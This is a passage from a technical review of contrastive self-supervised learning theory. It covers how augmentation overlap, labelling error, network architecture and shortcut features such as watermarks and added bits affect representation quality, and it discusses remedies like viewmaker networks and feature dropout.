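Perfect alignment is a strong idealisation. It would put the spaniel and the husky on the same point, so no probe could tell the breeds apart. In the six-view example, the spectral loss is lower when the vectors have four numbers and the views of each dog stay distinct. A wide network can therefore reach a lower spectral loss by keeping some of the differences within a class.

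### Measuring overlap

Zhang and colleagues estimated the graph at different crop sizes on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. They cropped each image 20 times and drew an edge between two images if their most similar crops were close enough in the feature space of an already trained network.

| Share of the image a crop keeps | Linear probe (%) | Edges in the estimated graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
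| 99–100% | 25 | Almost none |
| 8–100% | 75 | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29 | 87.6% between classes |

Edges drawn at random would join different classes 90% of the time, so the tiniest crops carry almost no information about class. SimCLR uses the middle setting. However, the graph depends on which network measures similarity, and it connects views that are "close", a weaker condition than the identical views in the theory.

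In theory, the amount of augmentation needed also depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for points scattered at random, the minimum strength needed to link a class falls as the number of examples grows. The minimum is higher for high-dimensional data. Random noise strong enough to link photographs would ruin them, which may be why people use crops and colour changes instead.

Testing every possible crop of every photograph for a match is impossible, so both papers instead measure the share of views whose nearest neighbour in the network's feature space comes from a different photograph. Wang and colleagues call this the average confusion ratio. As the crops get stronger, the ratio measured before training rises steadily, while the accuracy after training rises and then falls. The ratio alone cannot predict accuracy because a match between two huskies raises it as much as a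 match between a husky and a ship.

The change in confusion during training is more informative. The second measure divides one minus the final ratio by one minus the initial ratio. If 40% of views are confused at the start and 10% at the end, the measure is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the crops are so weak that only 5% of views are confused at the start and none at the end, it is 1.05. A high value means the views overlapped a lot at first, but training still brought the views of each photograph together. On three datasets of small images, this measure rose and fell with accuracy, both for SimCLR and for BYOL, which has no negatives.

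In the 2025 paper, a version of the overlap measure that averages distances, which makes it less sensitive to a few odd crops, had a correlation of 0.954 with linear probe accuracy across CIFAR-10 models trained with different augmentations. The best earlier label-free measure, which tests how well a linear classifier can predict an image's rotation from the representation, reached 0.905. The InfoNCE loss mostly stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, so although it is supposed to track mutual information, it was a poor guide to which model was better. These correlations come from one small dataset, and changing the augmentations alters which cues the network can use as well as the overlap.

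### When a crop loses its class

*How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of label consistency. It gives the example of four random crops of a dog photograph, labelled "dog", "ship", "fog" and "blanket". In the paper's bounds, $a$ is the labelling error, the probability that a view has lost its original's class.

A mislabelled crop does harm in two ways. If a photograph of a dog gives one crop of the dog and another of a blanket, training pulls the two crops together, so the class spreads out. And if photographs of a dog and a ship both give crops of fog, those crops link the two classes. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the contrastive loss and the classification loss. One term measures the spread of correctly labelled positives around their class average, and another measures the spread of mislabelled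 ones, which is zero when there are no labelling errors.

Their bound on the share of wrong answers uses the same reasoning as the $4a/g$ above. With $g$ again the cost of the cheapest pattern the encoder didn't learn, a linear probe on the optimal encoder has an error of at most

$$\frac{4a}{g}+8a.$$

The extra $8a$ accounts for, among other things, views that even the best classifier would misclassify. With $a=0.01$ and $g=0.4$, the error bound is 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18, so the probe is at least 82% accurate.

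The formula comes from HaoChen and colleagues, who define $a$ slightly differently. They count how often the best classifier fails to recover the photograph's class from a view, whereas Chen and colleagues count how often the view no longer shows that class. If every blanket in the dataset appears with a dog, a crop showing only a blanket is an error by the second definition but not by the first, because a classifier can learn to label blankets as dogs. Chen and colleagues' count is never smaller than HaoChen and colleagues', so the bound still holds with it but can be looser.

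Stronger augmentation raises both $a$ and $g$. For example, suppose the four photographs can also produce a crop of plain fog that looks the same for all of them. A classifier can only guess between dog and ship from fog, so $a$, by the first definition, is half the share of fog crops. For two-dimensional vectors, $g$ is the share of crops that could also have come from another photograph.

| Crops | Only this photograph | Shared within the class | Fog | $a$ | $g$ | Bound on the error |
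| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Small | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Smaller crops contain less detail specific to one photograph, so more of them match crops from other photographs, but they also miss the subject more often. With large crops, the pattern that separates dogs from ships has a loss of 0.01, and the one that separates the two breeds has a loss of 0.03. This difference is so small that an imperfectly trained network could easily learn the wrong pattern.

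The bound is very loose. In all three rows, an ideal encoder would be wrong on only half of the fog crops, an error of 0.5%, 1% and 5% respectively. Since $g$ cannot exceed 1, the bound is never below $12a$, so it guarantees nothing once the labelling error passes 8.3%.

### Simplifying the images

To reduce labelling errors, Chen and colleagues simplify each image before augmenting it. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a 32 × 32 grid of pixel values as a sum of 32 layers. Each layer is a column pattern multiplied by a row pattern, and its singular value gives its strength. The weakest layers mostly hold fine detail. Chen and colleagues keep the strongest $q$ layers and discard the rest, assuming that the strong layers carry the meaning and the weak ones contribute to labelling errors.

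They trained SimCLR on the simplified images for 100 passes and then fitted a classifier with a small number of labels.

| Layers kept (of 32) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (%) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (%) | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 68.82 | 63.20 | 38.48 |
| 30 | 69.48 | 63.36 | 38.81 |
| 25 | 69.75 | 63.96 | 40.10 |
| 20 | 69.87 | 62.23 | 39.05 |
| 15 | 69.01 | 60.97 | 38.98 |
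| 10 | 68.26 | 60.06 | 38.10 |

Discarding the weakest layers raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.6 points at best, and discarding too many lowered it. On STL-10, accuracy rose from 71.5% with all 96 layers to 73.1% with 90, but fell to 67.5% with 10. The strong layers matter most. On CIFAR-10, removing only the two strongest gave 57.3% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for removing the eighth and ninth.

They explain the decline by a second effect of simplification: it can weaken the links in the graph and so lower $g$. Longer vectors should compensate, because an encoder that learns more patterns leaves only the more heavily penalised ones unlearned. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the spectral loss rose from 67.7% with vectors of 128 numbers to 69.1% with 1,024, but fell back to 68.7% with 2,048, which the bound doesn't predict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and recommend a moderate length.

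Adding images from a generative model can also strengthen the links, by filling the gaps between real photographs. With weak augmentation on CIFAR-10, SimCLR reached 70.1% accuracy with neither generated images nor simplification, 70.9% with generated images alone, 71.0% with simplification alone and 71.2% with both.

The gains are small, and the accuracies are given without a spread over repeated runs. Dropping two layers added 0.66 points after 100 passes and 0.40 after 500. The baselines are also low. HaoChen and colleagues got 83.7% from SimCLR on CIFAR-10 after 200 passes, compared with 70.9% here, although the two groups trained their classifiers differently.

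The larger doubt is whether simplification helps by reducing labelling error. Chen and colleagues don't report the error after simplification, so we don't know whether it fell. They assume that it falls and then rises as layers are removed, but their experiments show only that accuracy rises and then falls. A crop that misses the dog and shows a blanket also still shows a blanket after the faintest detail is gone. Simplification might instead help by, for instance, removing fine texture that the network could use to match two crops without recognising what they show.

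They estimate the labelling error without simplification for four sets of augmentations on CIFAR-10 but don't say how. "Standard" here means crops with colour changes, flips, greyscale and blurring.

| Augmentations | Estimated labelling error (%) | Accuracy, all layers (%) | Accuracy, 30 layers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crops only | 27.9 | 58.56 | 58.83 |
| Standard | 37.5 | 68.82 | 69.48 |
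| Crops, with rectangles and patches blanked out | 42.1 | 50.53 | 51.00 |
| Standard, with rectangles blanked out | 48.3 | 62.90 | 64.86 |

If these estimates are roughly right, the bound is useless here, since $8a$ alone ranges from 2.2 to 3.9 and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Simplification helped most where the estimated labelling error was highest, which fits the explanation, but the benefits in the other three rows don't follow the order of their estimated errors.

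Labelling error does not predict accuracy either. Adding blanked-out rectangles to the standard augmentations raised the error and lowered accuracy, as the theory predicts. But crops alone had the lowest error of the four augmentation sets, and the standard set was ten points more accurate even though its extra distortions change the label more often.

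## When equal losses give different features

The theories of augmentation overlap use only the augmentations and the value of the loss to derive an accuracy that should hold for any network that reaches this loss. Tschannen and colleagues had already found that two architectures with equal information estimates gave features of different quality. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) built an example in which two encoders have the same augmentations and the same loss, yet one classifies perfectly and the other does no better than chance.

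### Strings of plus and minus ones

Each input is a string of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first ten. The augmentation makes a view by multiplying the other 40 by a single random number between 0 and 1. For example, with two coordinates that determine the label and three that don't, (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1) might become (+1, −1, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3). These augmentations seem ideal because they change only the coordinates that don't affect the label.

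Saunshi and colleagues compared two encoders that reach the lowest possible loss with encoders they trained on 50,000 strings. The small network has one hidden layer of 100 units. Weight decay penalises large weights. The figures for trained encoders are averages over ten runs.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal, useful | 4.939 | 100 |
| Ideal, useless | 4.939 | 50 |
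| Small network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Small network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear model | 5.134 | 99.5 |

Among the trained encoders, the linear model has the highest loss and the best accuracy. Weight decay changed the small network's loss by 0.001 and its accuracy by 15 points. However, Saunshi and colleagues used labels to choose the decay strength that gave the best accuracy.

This happens because shrinking a coordinate never changes its sign. Taking the signs of a view recovers the original string, so all 50 signs are equally stable. An encoder that copies the first ten coordinates and one that outputs the signs of ten others both give every view of a string the same vector and spread the strings equally evenly, so they have the same loss. But the second encoder's output contains no information about the label.

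A linear model cannot compute signs, so if it gives weight to a shrunken coordinate, its output varies with the shrinking factor and no longer matches across two views of one string. By the measure defined for the augmentation graph, the mismatch between views is 0 for each of the first ten coordinates and 1/4 for each of the others. The 1/4 arises because the squared factor averages 1/3 and the square of the average factor is 1/4, which gives 1 − (1/4)/(1/3) = 1/4. Training therefore favours the coordinates that matter in a linear model, but not in a network that can compute signs.

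The linear model has a higher loss because it spreads the strings less evenly. Copying the first ten coordinates and scaling the result to length one gives a loss of 5.134 at a temperature of 0.5 with 1,022 negatives, which matches the trained model's loss. A flexible encoder can spread the strings more evenly by computing nonlinear functions of the coordinates. The loss is the same whether these functions use the first ten coordinates or ten of the other forty.

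### Why the loss value cannot be enough

Augmentations are *disjoint* if no view can come from two different inputs. The strings satisfy this condition, because each view reveals its original. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the problem then arises for any data. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely inputs, half with each label, and the encoder outputs $d$ numbers, with $d$ much smaller than $N$. For every encoder there is another whose loss is at least as low, but on which even the best linear classifier has an error of at least

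$$\frac12-O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right).$$

The proof has three steps.

1. **Collapse.** Give all views of an input the average of their vectors. An encoder can do this because each view reveals its input. The loss is convex in the inner products, so it cannot rise.
2. **Shuffle.** Each input now has a single vector, and the loss averages over all pairs of inputs with equal weight. Exchanging the vectors among the inputs leaves it unchanged, as in the argument of Wu and colleagues for training without augmentations.
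3. **Count.** There are far more ways to assign the labels to the vectors than a linear classifier can reproduce, even roughly, so some shuffle defeats every linear classifier.

If 1,000 inputs are represented by vectors of two numbers, a line through the origin can divide them in at most 2,000 ways, but there are about $10^{299}$ ways to give half of the points each label. Fewer than one in a thousand of these labellings agree with any of the 2,000 divisions on at least 600 points. So there is a shuffle for which every line through the origin is wrong on more than 40% of the inputs. For the strings, with $2^{50}$ inputs and 20 outputs, the guaranteed error is within a millionth of 50%.

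The first step fails if all vectors must have length one, since an average of such vectors is usually shorter. In that case, Saunshi and colleagues shuffle the vectors among images, keeping the vectors for each image's views together. For example, the spaniel's view gets the vector that the husky's view had under the same crop and colour shift. This requires that the same random transformations apply to every image and that different transformations of an image give different views.

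Suppose a theorem bounds the error at 10% using only the augmentations, the number of outputs and the loss. The bound would also apply to the shuffled encoder, whose loss is no higher, but that encoder's error exceeds 10%. So when augmentations are disjoint, any correct bound of this kind must allow an error close to 50%.

The guarantee of HaoChen and colleagues is correct but gives no useful bound in this case. Their augmentation graph has a separate piece for each input, so $g$, the smallest penalty on any pattern the encoder didn't learn, is zero unless the vectors' dimension $d$ is at least the number of inputs $N$. A small overlap between views of different inputs doesn't help much. If a classifier can identify the input a view came from with error rate $e$, then $g$ is at most $2e/(1-d/N)$. When $e$ is 0.5%, $g$ is at most about 0.01, and the bound $4a/g$ exceeds 100% unless $a$ is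 below about 0.25%.

Changing the loss does not remove the ambiguity either. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that contrastive learning recovers the hidden variables behind the data if a positive partner can land anywhere on the sphere. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) study augmentations that hold some hidden variables fixed, as the shrinking does with the first ten coordinates. They prove that an encoder that distorts the geometry can then reach a strictly lower loss than any encoder that preserves it. With their corrected loss, encoders that preserve the geometry are again among the best solutions, but other encoders do equally well, so the choice between them depends on the architecture.

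### Do real augmentations overlap?

Saunshi and colleagues tested how close ordinary augmentations of different images are to being disjoint. For each class of CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the class's 5,000 images an augmented view came from. It was right on more than 99.5% of fresh views of the same images, with both the full SimCLR augmentations and weaker sets.

By the calculation above, such a figure would make the overlap guarantee nearly useless. But the test compares only 5,000 images at a time, whereas HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee covers all possible photographs and relies on the network to generalise to them. How well the network generalises depends on its architecture.

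In another experiment they deliberately made the augmentations disjoint by computing a 128-bit code from each original image and writing it into 16 of the 1,024 pixels of every view of it. The picture looks almost the same, but the code identifies the original. They then trained three architectures with the SimCLR loss: a ResNet-18, a convolutional network; a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them by attention; and an MLP-Mixer, which processes patches with simple fully connected layers.

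The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their features classified images hardly better than guessing. The ResNet did not use the code, and its features classified images about as well as when the code was absent, although its loss was far from the minimum. Its small filters, applied in the same way at every position, probably make it hard to detect the code's exact values at particular pixels. Contrastive learning can therefore work without overlap, which no theory based on overlap explains. But the code is artificial, and ordinary photographs rarely contain such an identifier.

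With the full SimCLR augmentations and no code, the three architectures behaved similarly. The differences grew when Saunshi and colleagues left out random cropping, and then flipping too. The similar results under full augmentations don't show that strong augmentations make the architecture unimportant, because encoders with a low contrastive loss and poor accuracy exist for the standard augmentations too. Saunshi and colleagues produced one in their class-removal experiment by training a ResNet with these augmentations and subtracting from each representation the average representation of its class before computing the loss. Ordinary training doesn't find such encoders.

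This procedure uses the labels, so it gives a function of the view alone only if each view determines its class. Chen and colleagues' estimates of labelling error make that doubtful for small crops. The procedure still suggests that a low loss is compatible with bad features on real images, but the result is less clean than the one for strings.

For text, Saunshi and colleagues used AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, and compared a bag-of-words model, which averages one learned vector per word, with a GRU (a recurrent network) and a transformer. The bag of words always reached about 90% accuracy, with a somewhat higher contrastive loss than the other two. How well those did depended on the augmentation:

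| How a view arises from an article | GRU | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop 30% of the words | Good | Poor, despite a very low loss |
| Drop 30% and shuffle the rest | Good | Better, but still behind the bag of words |
| Take the first or second half | Poor | Poor |
| Take either half or the whole article | Good | Good |

The last row is hard to explain by overlap. Allowing the whole article as a view makes two articles less likely to produce the same view, yet it fixed the failure in both networks. Saunshi and colleagues suspected that the networks had failed because they were trained on altered articles and then had to classify whole ones. But the results barely changed when the researchers averaged the representations of many altered copies instead.

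They also trained versions with only two outputs, so that they could plot the representations on a circle. The transformer put the views of each article at nearly the same point, but it spread each of the four topics around the circle in the same way, so no line could separate them. Ordinary training thus produced the arrangement that the shuffling proof constructs.

### Guarantees that include the network

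The proof leaves open guarantees that depend on the kind of encoder. Saunshi and colleagues prove one for encoders that are linear in some fixed set of features. It needs those features to be able to express the label approximately, and it replaces the costs in the augmentation graph with the costs of patterns that a linear encoder can compute. For the strings, with the first coordinate as the label, the classification error is at most

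$$32\,k\,\big(L-L_{\text{lin}}\big),$$

where $k=10$ is the number of coordinates that the augmentation leaves alone, $L$ is the encoder's spectral contrastive loss, and $L_{\text{lin}}$ is the lowest such loss of any linear encoder. An encoder within 0.0001 of the best linear one is therefore at least 96.8% accurate. The comparison is only with other linear encoders, so it doesn't matter that a nonlinear encoder could reach a lower loss. The theorem doesn't cover even the small network in the table, whose behaviour Saunshi and colleagues leave as an open problem.

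HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, extend the idea to nonlinear encoders. They look for groups of views that the architecture can mark exactly, with an output of 1 inside the group and 0 outside, but cannot divide further without separating many positive pairs. The graph may contain a very large number of separate pieces, perhaps one per string, while the architecture can mark only a few groups. A linear probe has a small error if positive pairs rarely cross between groups, the label is constant within each group, and the encoder has exactly one output per group.

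Suppose there are ten equally large groups and 1% of positive pairs cross between them. Suppose also that any function the network can compute varies at least 0.2 times as much between the views of a positive pair as between two random views from the same group. The bound on the mean squared error is then (0.01/0.2) × 0.1/(0.1 − 0.01), or about 0.056. In a test on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 could implement only a small number of such groups, as the theory requires. With more outputs than groups, the guarantee no longer holds, because a limited network might fill the spare outputs with the wrong features.

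Both of these results concern the spectral loss or a close relative. Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, prove a guarantee for InfoNCE itself with any number of negatives. Their encoder consists of $d$ yes-or-no functions from a restricted class, so it sends each image to one of $2^d$ corners of a cube. They make two assumptions:

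- Any function in the class that splits a cluster, such as the dogs, must also separate some image in it from one of that image's own augmentations. The images of a cluster need not share any views.
- Some encoder in the class sends each cluster to a single corner and fills all the corners equally.

The encoders with the lowest loss are then exactly those that keep every cluster together and fill the corners equally. If there are as many clusters as corners, a small nonlinear classifier on top makes no errors on any task that respects the clusters. Parulekar and colleagues also show that the restriction is necessary. If the encoder can use any yes-or-no functions, some dataset satisfies both assumptions for the restricted class, yet an encoder with the lowest loss has an error of at least 50% on it, whatever classifier follows.

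The first assumption is strong, and the strings violate it even for functions that just take the sign of a weighted sum. For example, the sign of the eleventh coordinate separates strings that agree on the first ten, but it never separates a string from its own views. The second assumption requires perfectly balanced clusters. Without it, Parulekar and colleagues prove only that the best encoder keeps clusters together if it already fills the corners almost evenly, and even that result requires a stronger version of the first assumption and many negatives.

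These theorems assume that the architecture prefers the right groups. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, from July 2026, instead calculates what one architecture learns. The network has a single layer of filters, averages each filter's response over the whole image, and ends with a linear layer. The images can be anything whose statistics are the same at every position, including random noise. For a range of simple augmentations, the best filters are sinusoids, each responding to stripes of one width and direction. The last layer ignores some stripe widths and rescales the responses to the rest so that they vary equally, which is known as partial whitening.

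With the easiest augmentations, every choice of stripe widths gives the same loss, so there is no reason to expect useful features. Adding noise to the crops narrows the choice. Fine stripes are faint in natural images and easily lost in the noise, but spreading the outputs evenly favours faint stripes. The compromise is a band of medium widths. Networks trained on photographs, on fractal noise and on images of overlapping random shapes all learned sinusoids, as predicted.

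Training also made the features better for recognising CIFAR-10 images, but most of the improvement came from whitening. Applying partial whitening directly to the pixels, without training a network, did about as well for most augmentations. The exception was the strong set of augmentations that good systems use, with crops of random size and shape and nonlinear colour changes. With these augmentations, the filters became localised and captured more than whitening, and the theory doesn't predict them. The theory also uses a substitute loss that equals InfoNCE only when the outputs are Gaussian. When several solutions have the same loss, the experiments suggest that the path of gradient descent influences which one the network reaches.

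In October 2026, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, took a different route and put the missing quantity into the bound itself. The *internal discrepancy* of an encoder is the average distance between the mean vector of an input's views and the mean vector of its class. For a classifier that compares each vector with the class averages, they prove

$$L_{\text{sup}}\;\le\;L_{\text{con}}+\eta\cdot\text{Disc},$$

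where $L_{\text{sup}}$ is a classification loss similar to cross-entropy, $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss, and $\eta$ limits how fast the contrastive loss can change when the positive's vector moves. The inequality needs no assumption about overlap or architecture.

The new term measures how far images lie from the average of their class. Suppose the spaniel, the husky and the two ships are on the corners of a square. If the dogs are on neighbouring corners, each is 0.71 away from their average. If they are on opposite corners, their average is the centre of the square and each is 1 away from it. The contrastive loss is −1.13 in both cases. Wang and colleagues also prove that the term cannot be dropped. In their example, the vectors of each class cancel out, so every class average is zero and the classifier can only guess, even though the contrastive loss can be arbitrarily close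 to its minimum.

The bound doesn't show which architectures or training settings make the discrepancy small, and computing it requires the class labels. The assumptions of earlier theories, including those of HaoChen and Ma and of Parulekar and colleagues, can be read as different ways of limiting the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues use a label-free substitute, a penalty on the distance between vectors that are already close together. It improved linear probes on three image datasets, most clearly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. But the penalty depends only on the distances between vectors, so shuffling the vectors among the inputs leaves it unchanged too.

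## Augmentations that destroy the label and still help

When several encoders reach the same low loss, training tends to find one that uses the features easiest to read from the input. If those features already identify the true partner, learning the rest barely lowers the loss. This feature suppression kept Tonmoy's audio model from learning emotion, and it complicates the advice to use only label-preserving augmentations. The easy feature may be the label for somebody's task, and hiding it in some of the views can make the network learn the other features.

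### How few bits it takes

Suppose each of 10,000 photographs carries a unique random serial number that the augmentations leave intact. Telling the photographs apart takes 13.3 bits, which the serial number provides, so a network that encodes the number can match two views of the same photograph without distinguishing dogs from ships.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested a controlled version of this case by drawing a random integer for each image and storing each of its binary digits as an extra channel next to red, green and blue. SimCLR's augmentations changed only the colour channels, so both views of an image had the same bits. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 added bits were enough to make the network ignore the picture completely. A few bits also ruined the features on MNIST and ImageNet. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and a memory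 of earlier negatives did not prevent this. A lower temperature weakened the effect slightly but also gave worse features when there were no added bits.

A few bits are enough because the model only has to find each image's partner within a batch. In a batch of 1,024 images, a random 15-bit number is unique to its image 97% of the time, so the number alone brings the loss close to its minimum. The batch would have to grow exponentially with the number of easy bits before the network had to use the picture again. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images. The extra bits did far less harm to a variational autoencoder of the same size, presumably because it learns by reconstructing its input and so has to reproduce the picture as well as the bits.

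Ordinary content can also suppress other content. In another test, each image contained two handwritten digits, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. A linear probe was then tested on recognising digits of the smaller size.

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | Trained on labels (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
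| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 |

An untrained network gets about 17%, so SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit when the large one was present. The number of digits did not cause this, because SimCLR's accuracy stayed between 98% and 99% with up to eight digits of equal size.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, repeated the test with a watermark. They put a different random patch over a ninth of each image, in the top-left corner. SimCLR's loss on the watermarked CIFAR-10 images quickly dropped to almost zero. On larger datasets they compared SimCLR with their own method and with a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image.

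| Linear probe accuracy (%) | STL-10, clean | STL-10, watermarked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, watermarked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | 70.2 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 0.1 |
| Masked autoencoder | 55.5 | 56.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Zero-flow encoder | 49.8 | 52.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

With the watermark, SimCLR's accuracy is exactly at chance for both 10 and 1,000 classes. Without it, SimCLR is the best of the three. The ImageNet figures are so low because the networks were small.

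An encoder that keeps both the watermark and the picture shares at least as much information between views as one that keeps only the watermark, so maximising mutual information gives no reason to drop the picture. Wang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to blame the greediness of that objective. Once the watermark identifies every training image, there is no reason to keep the picture either, because InfoNCE is at its ceiling in both cases. The network then learns whichever solution is easier to reach, which depends on the architecture. The ResNet of Saunshi and colleagues ignored a code hidden in 16 pixels, but even a small convolutional network can read a patch covering a ninth of the image.

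### Why the loss allows it

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that better optimisation cannot prevent suppression. In their model, each input has several independent features, each with values spread evenly over a sphere, and the augmentations never turn two inputs into the same view. An encoder that outputs only the first feature is then perfectly aligned and uniform, so it has the lowest possible loss, and so does an encoder that outputs only the second. For every feature, some optimal encoder separates its values and another discards it.

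They then trained 33 encoders with different settings on images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten possible values of each. Encoders with a lower loss tended to recognise colour better, and shape and texture worse. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with digits copied over them, a lower loss also went with better digit recognition and worse object recognition. Colour is an easy feature, since a linear probe can read it well even from an untrained network.

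Making the matching harder, with a low temperature or with negatives close to the anchor, reversed the pattern. The encoders got better at shape and texture and worse at colour. A second theorem explains the trade-off. If the positive and all the negatives have the same value for a feature, that feature cannot help to identify the positive, and every encoder with the lowest loss discards it. This fits Tonmoy's result with actors who all spoke the same sentences, where the model got better at emotion and somewhat worse at keywords.

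To avoid the trade-off, Robinson and colleagues train on the ordinary loss and a modified one together. The modified loss moves the positive's vector away from the anchor by a distance $\varepsilon$ and every negative's vector towards it by the same distance, which weakens whatever the encoder currently uses to tell them apart. In terms of the similarities $s^+$ and $s_i$ to the positive and the negatives, the modified loss is

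$$\log\Big(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_i e^{(s_i-s^+)/\tau}\Big).$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a temperature of 0.2, each negative counts 2.7 times as much as usual, so the loss takes longer to level off. On the images with three features, this weighting improved how well the representation captured colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. On lung scans, it raised the share of variance explained in a measure of breathing capacity from 0.57 to 0.62, though not every medical outcome improved significantly.

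*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) trains in stages instead, so that later stages add new features without losing those already learned. According to Tonmoy, it draws each anchor's negatives from the anchor's own cluster, where the features learned so far do little to tell examples apart.

### Shortcuts in medical images

This can also happen without a planted shortcut. In *CytoNet*, Schiffer, Boztoprak and colleagues (2025) wanted an encoder that recognises areas of the human cerebral cortex, which differ in how their cells are layered, from microscope images of stained tissue. When they trained SimCLR on these images, its features grouped the images mainly by the form of the tissue and the pattern of blood vessels. For classifying 113 brain areas, SimCLR often did worse than a network trained on the labels from scratch.

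Schiffer and colleagues attribute this to the augmentations. Mild changes in brightness or geometry leave the blood vessels and cortical folds in place, so the network can use them to match two views. Stronger changes would distort the arrangement of cells that defines an area. Smaller crops would avoid some of the confusing structures but would no longer show all the cortical layers.

Their solution is to change the positive pairs. They located every image in a common three-dimensional map of the brain and gave each pair of images less weight the farther apart the two were. Neighbouring pieces of cortex usually belong to the same area but contain different vessels, so the vessels no longer help the model match them. With these pairs, the best models scored 0.32 on brains they had never seen, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best supervised contrastive model scored 0.28, and the best existing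 foundation model, a large network pretrained for general use, scored 0.12.

A study of leukaemia reports a similar problem, but with weaker evidence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, replace InfoNCE with a score that compares how much vectors vary between images and between views of one image. In a simulation, each item had 18 coordinates. The first two determined its class, and the other 16 were noise. The augmentation added a little noise to all 18. A simple classifier on SimCLR's features reached 58.0% accuracy on the two classes, close to guessing, compared with 85.3% for the new method.

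The augmentation failed in this simulation because the 16 irrelevant coordinates are enough to tell thousands of items apart without the two that matter. The irrelevant coordinates have a variance of 5 and the augmentation adds a variance of 1 to each view, so the two views' values have a correlation of 5/6. By the formula for Gaussian variables, the views share about 0.86 bits per irrelevant coordinate, or 13.7 bits in total.

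Wu and colleagues pretrained models on 10,298 images of white blood cells, then fine-tuned them on 82 patients to detect a dangerous form of leukaemia. Among 24 new patients, the model pretrained with SimCLR diagnosed 16 correctly and the one pretrained with the new method diagnosed 18. The difference of two patients may be chance, and they report no measure of uncertainty. They also don't identify any feature of the cells that SimCLR missed.

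### Common augmentations already change labels

The usual defence against shortcuts is an augmentation that scrambles the easy feature, as colour distortion does in SimCLR. But some downstream task often needs that feature. In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) question the view that good augmentations preserve the label, starting from augmentations already in use.

Colour often helps to predict a bird's species, and brightness helps to predict the time of day in a photograph, yet most image augmentation recipes shift hue and brightness at random. The purpose cannot be to make the encoder ignore these properties entirely. An encoder whose output never changed under a brightness shift would give every photograph the same representation, because a long enough series of shifts turns any photograph black. If people wanted encoders to ignore hue, they could convert every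 image to greyscale, but they avoid this because colour is useful for many tasks.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that augmentations work as *feature dropout*, removing a feature from some views so that the network cannot rely on that feature alone. The network can still learn the feature from the views that keep it.

### A network that learns to hide features

To test the idea, they needed augmentations that attack whatever the encoder relies on. Tamkin, Wu and Goodman (2020), in *Viewmaker Networks*, had already built a network for this purpose. It takes an image and some random numbers, and outputs a pattern of changes to add to the image. Two draws of the random numbers give the two views of a positive pair. Training alternates between the two networks, so that the encoder $f$ lowers the contrastive loss and the viewmaker $V$ raises it:

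$$\max_V\min_f\;\mathcal L\Big(f\big(x+V(x,\delta_1)\big),\,f\big(x+V(x,\delta_2)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the random numbers. Without a limit, the viewmaker could defeat the encoder by erasing the image. The total size of its changes is therefore fixed by a *distortion budget*, which in the image experiments averages 5% of the full range per pixel value. The viewmaker can make a faint change everywhere or a drastic change in a small region, and a shortcut may occupy only a small region. The generator of Tian and colleagues also worked against the encoders, but it needed labelled images to stop it from removing too much.

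On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the viewmaker's learned views gave 84.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for SimCLR's own augmentations, although the viewmaker cannot crop and enlarge an image. Random noise of the same total size gave only 52.0%, so the adversarial training matters. Adding the viewmaker to cropping and flipping raised accuracy from 73.2% to 83.1%, but adding it to SimCLR's full set of augmentations brought no gain.

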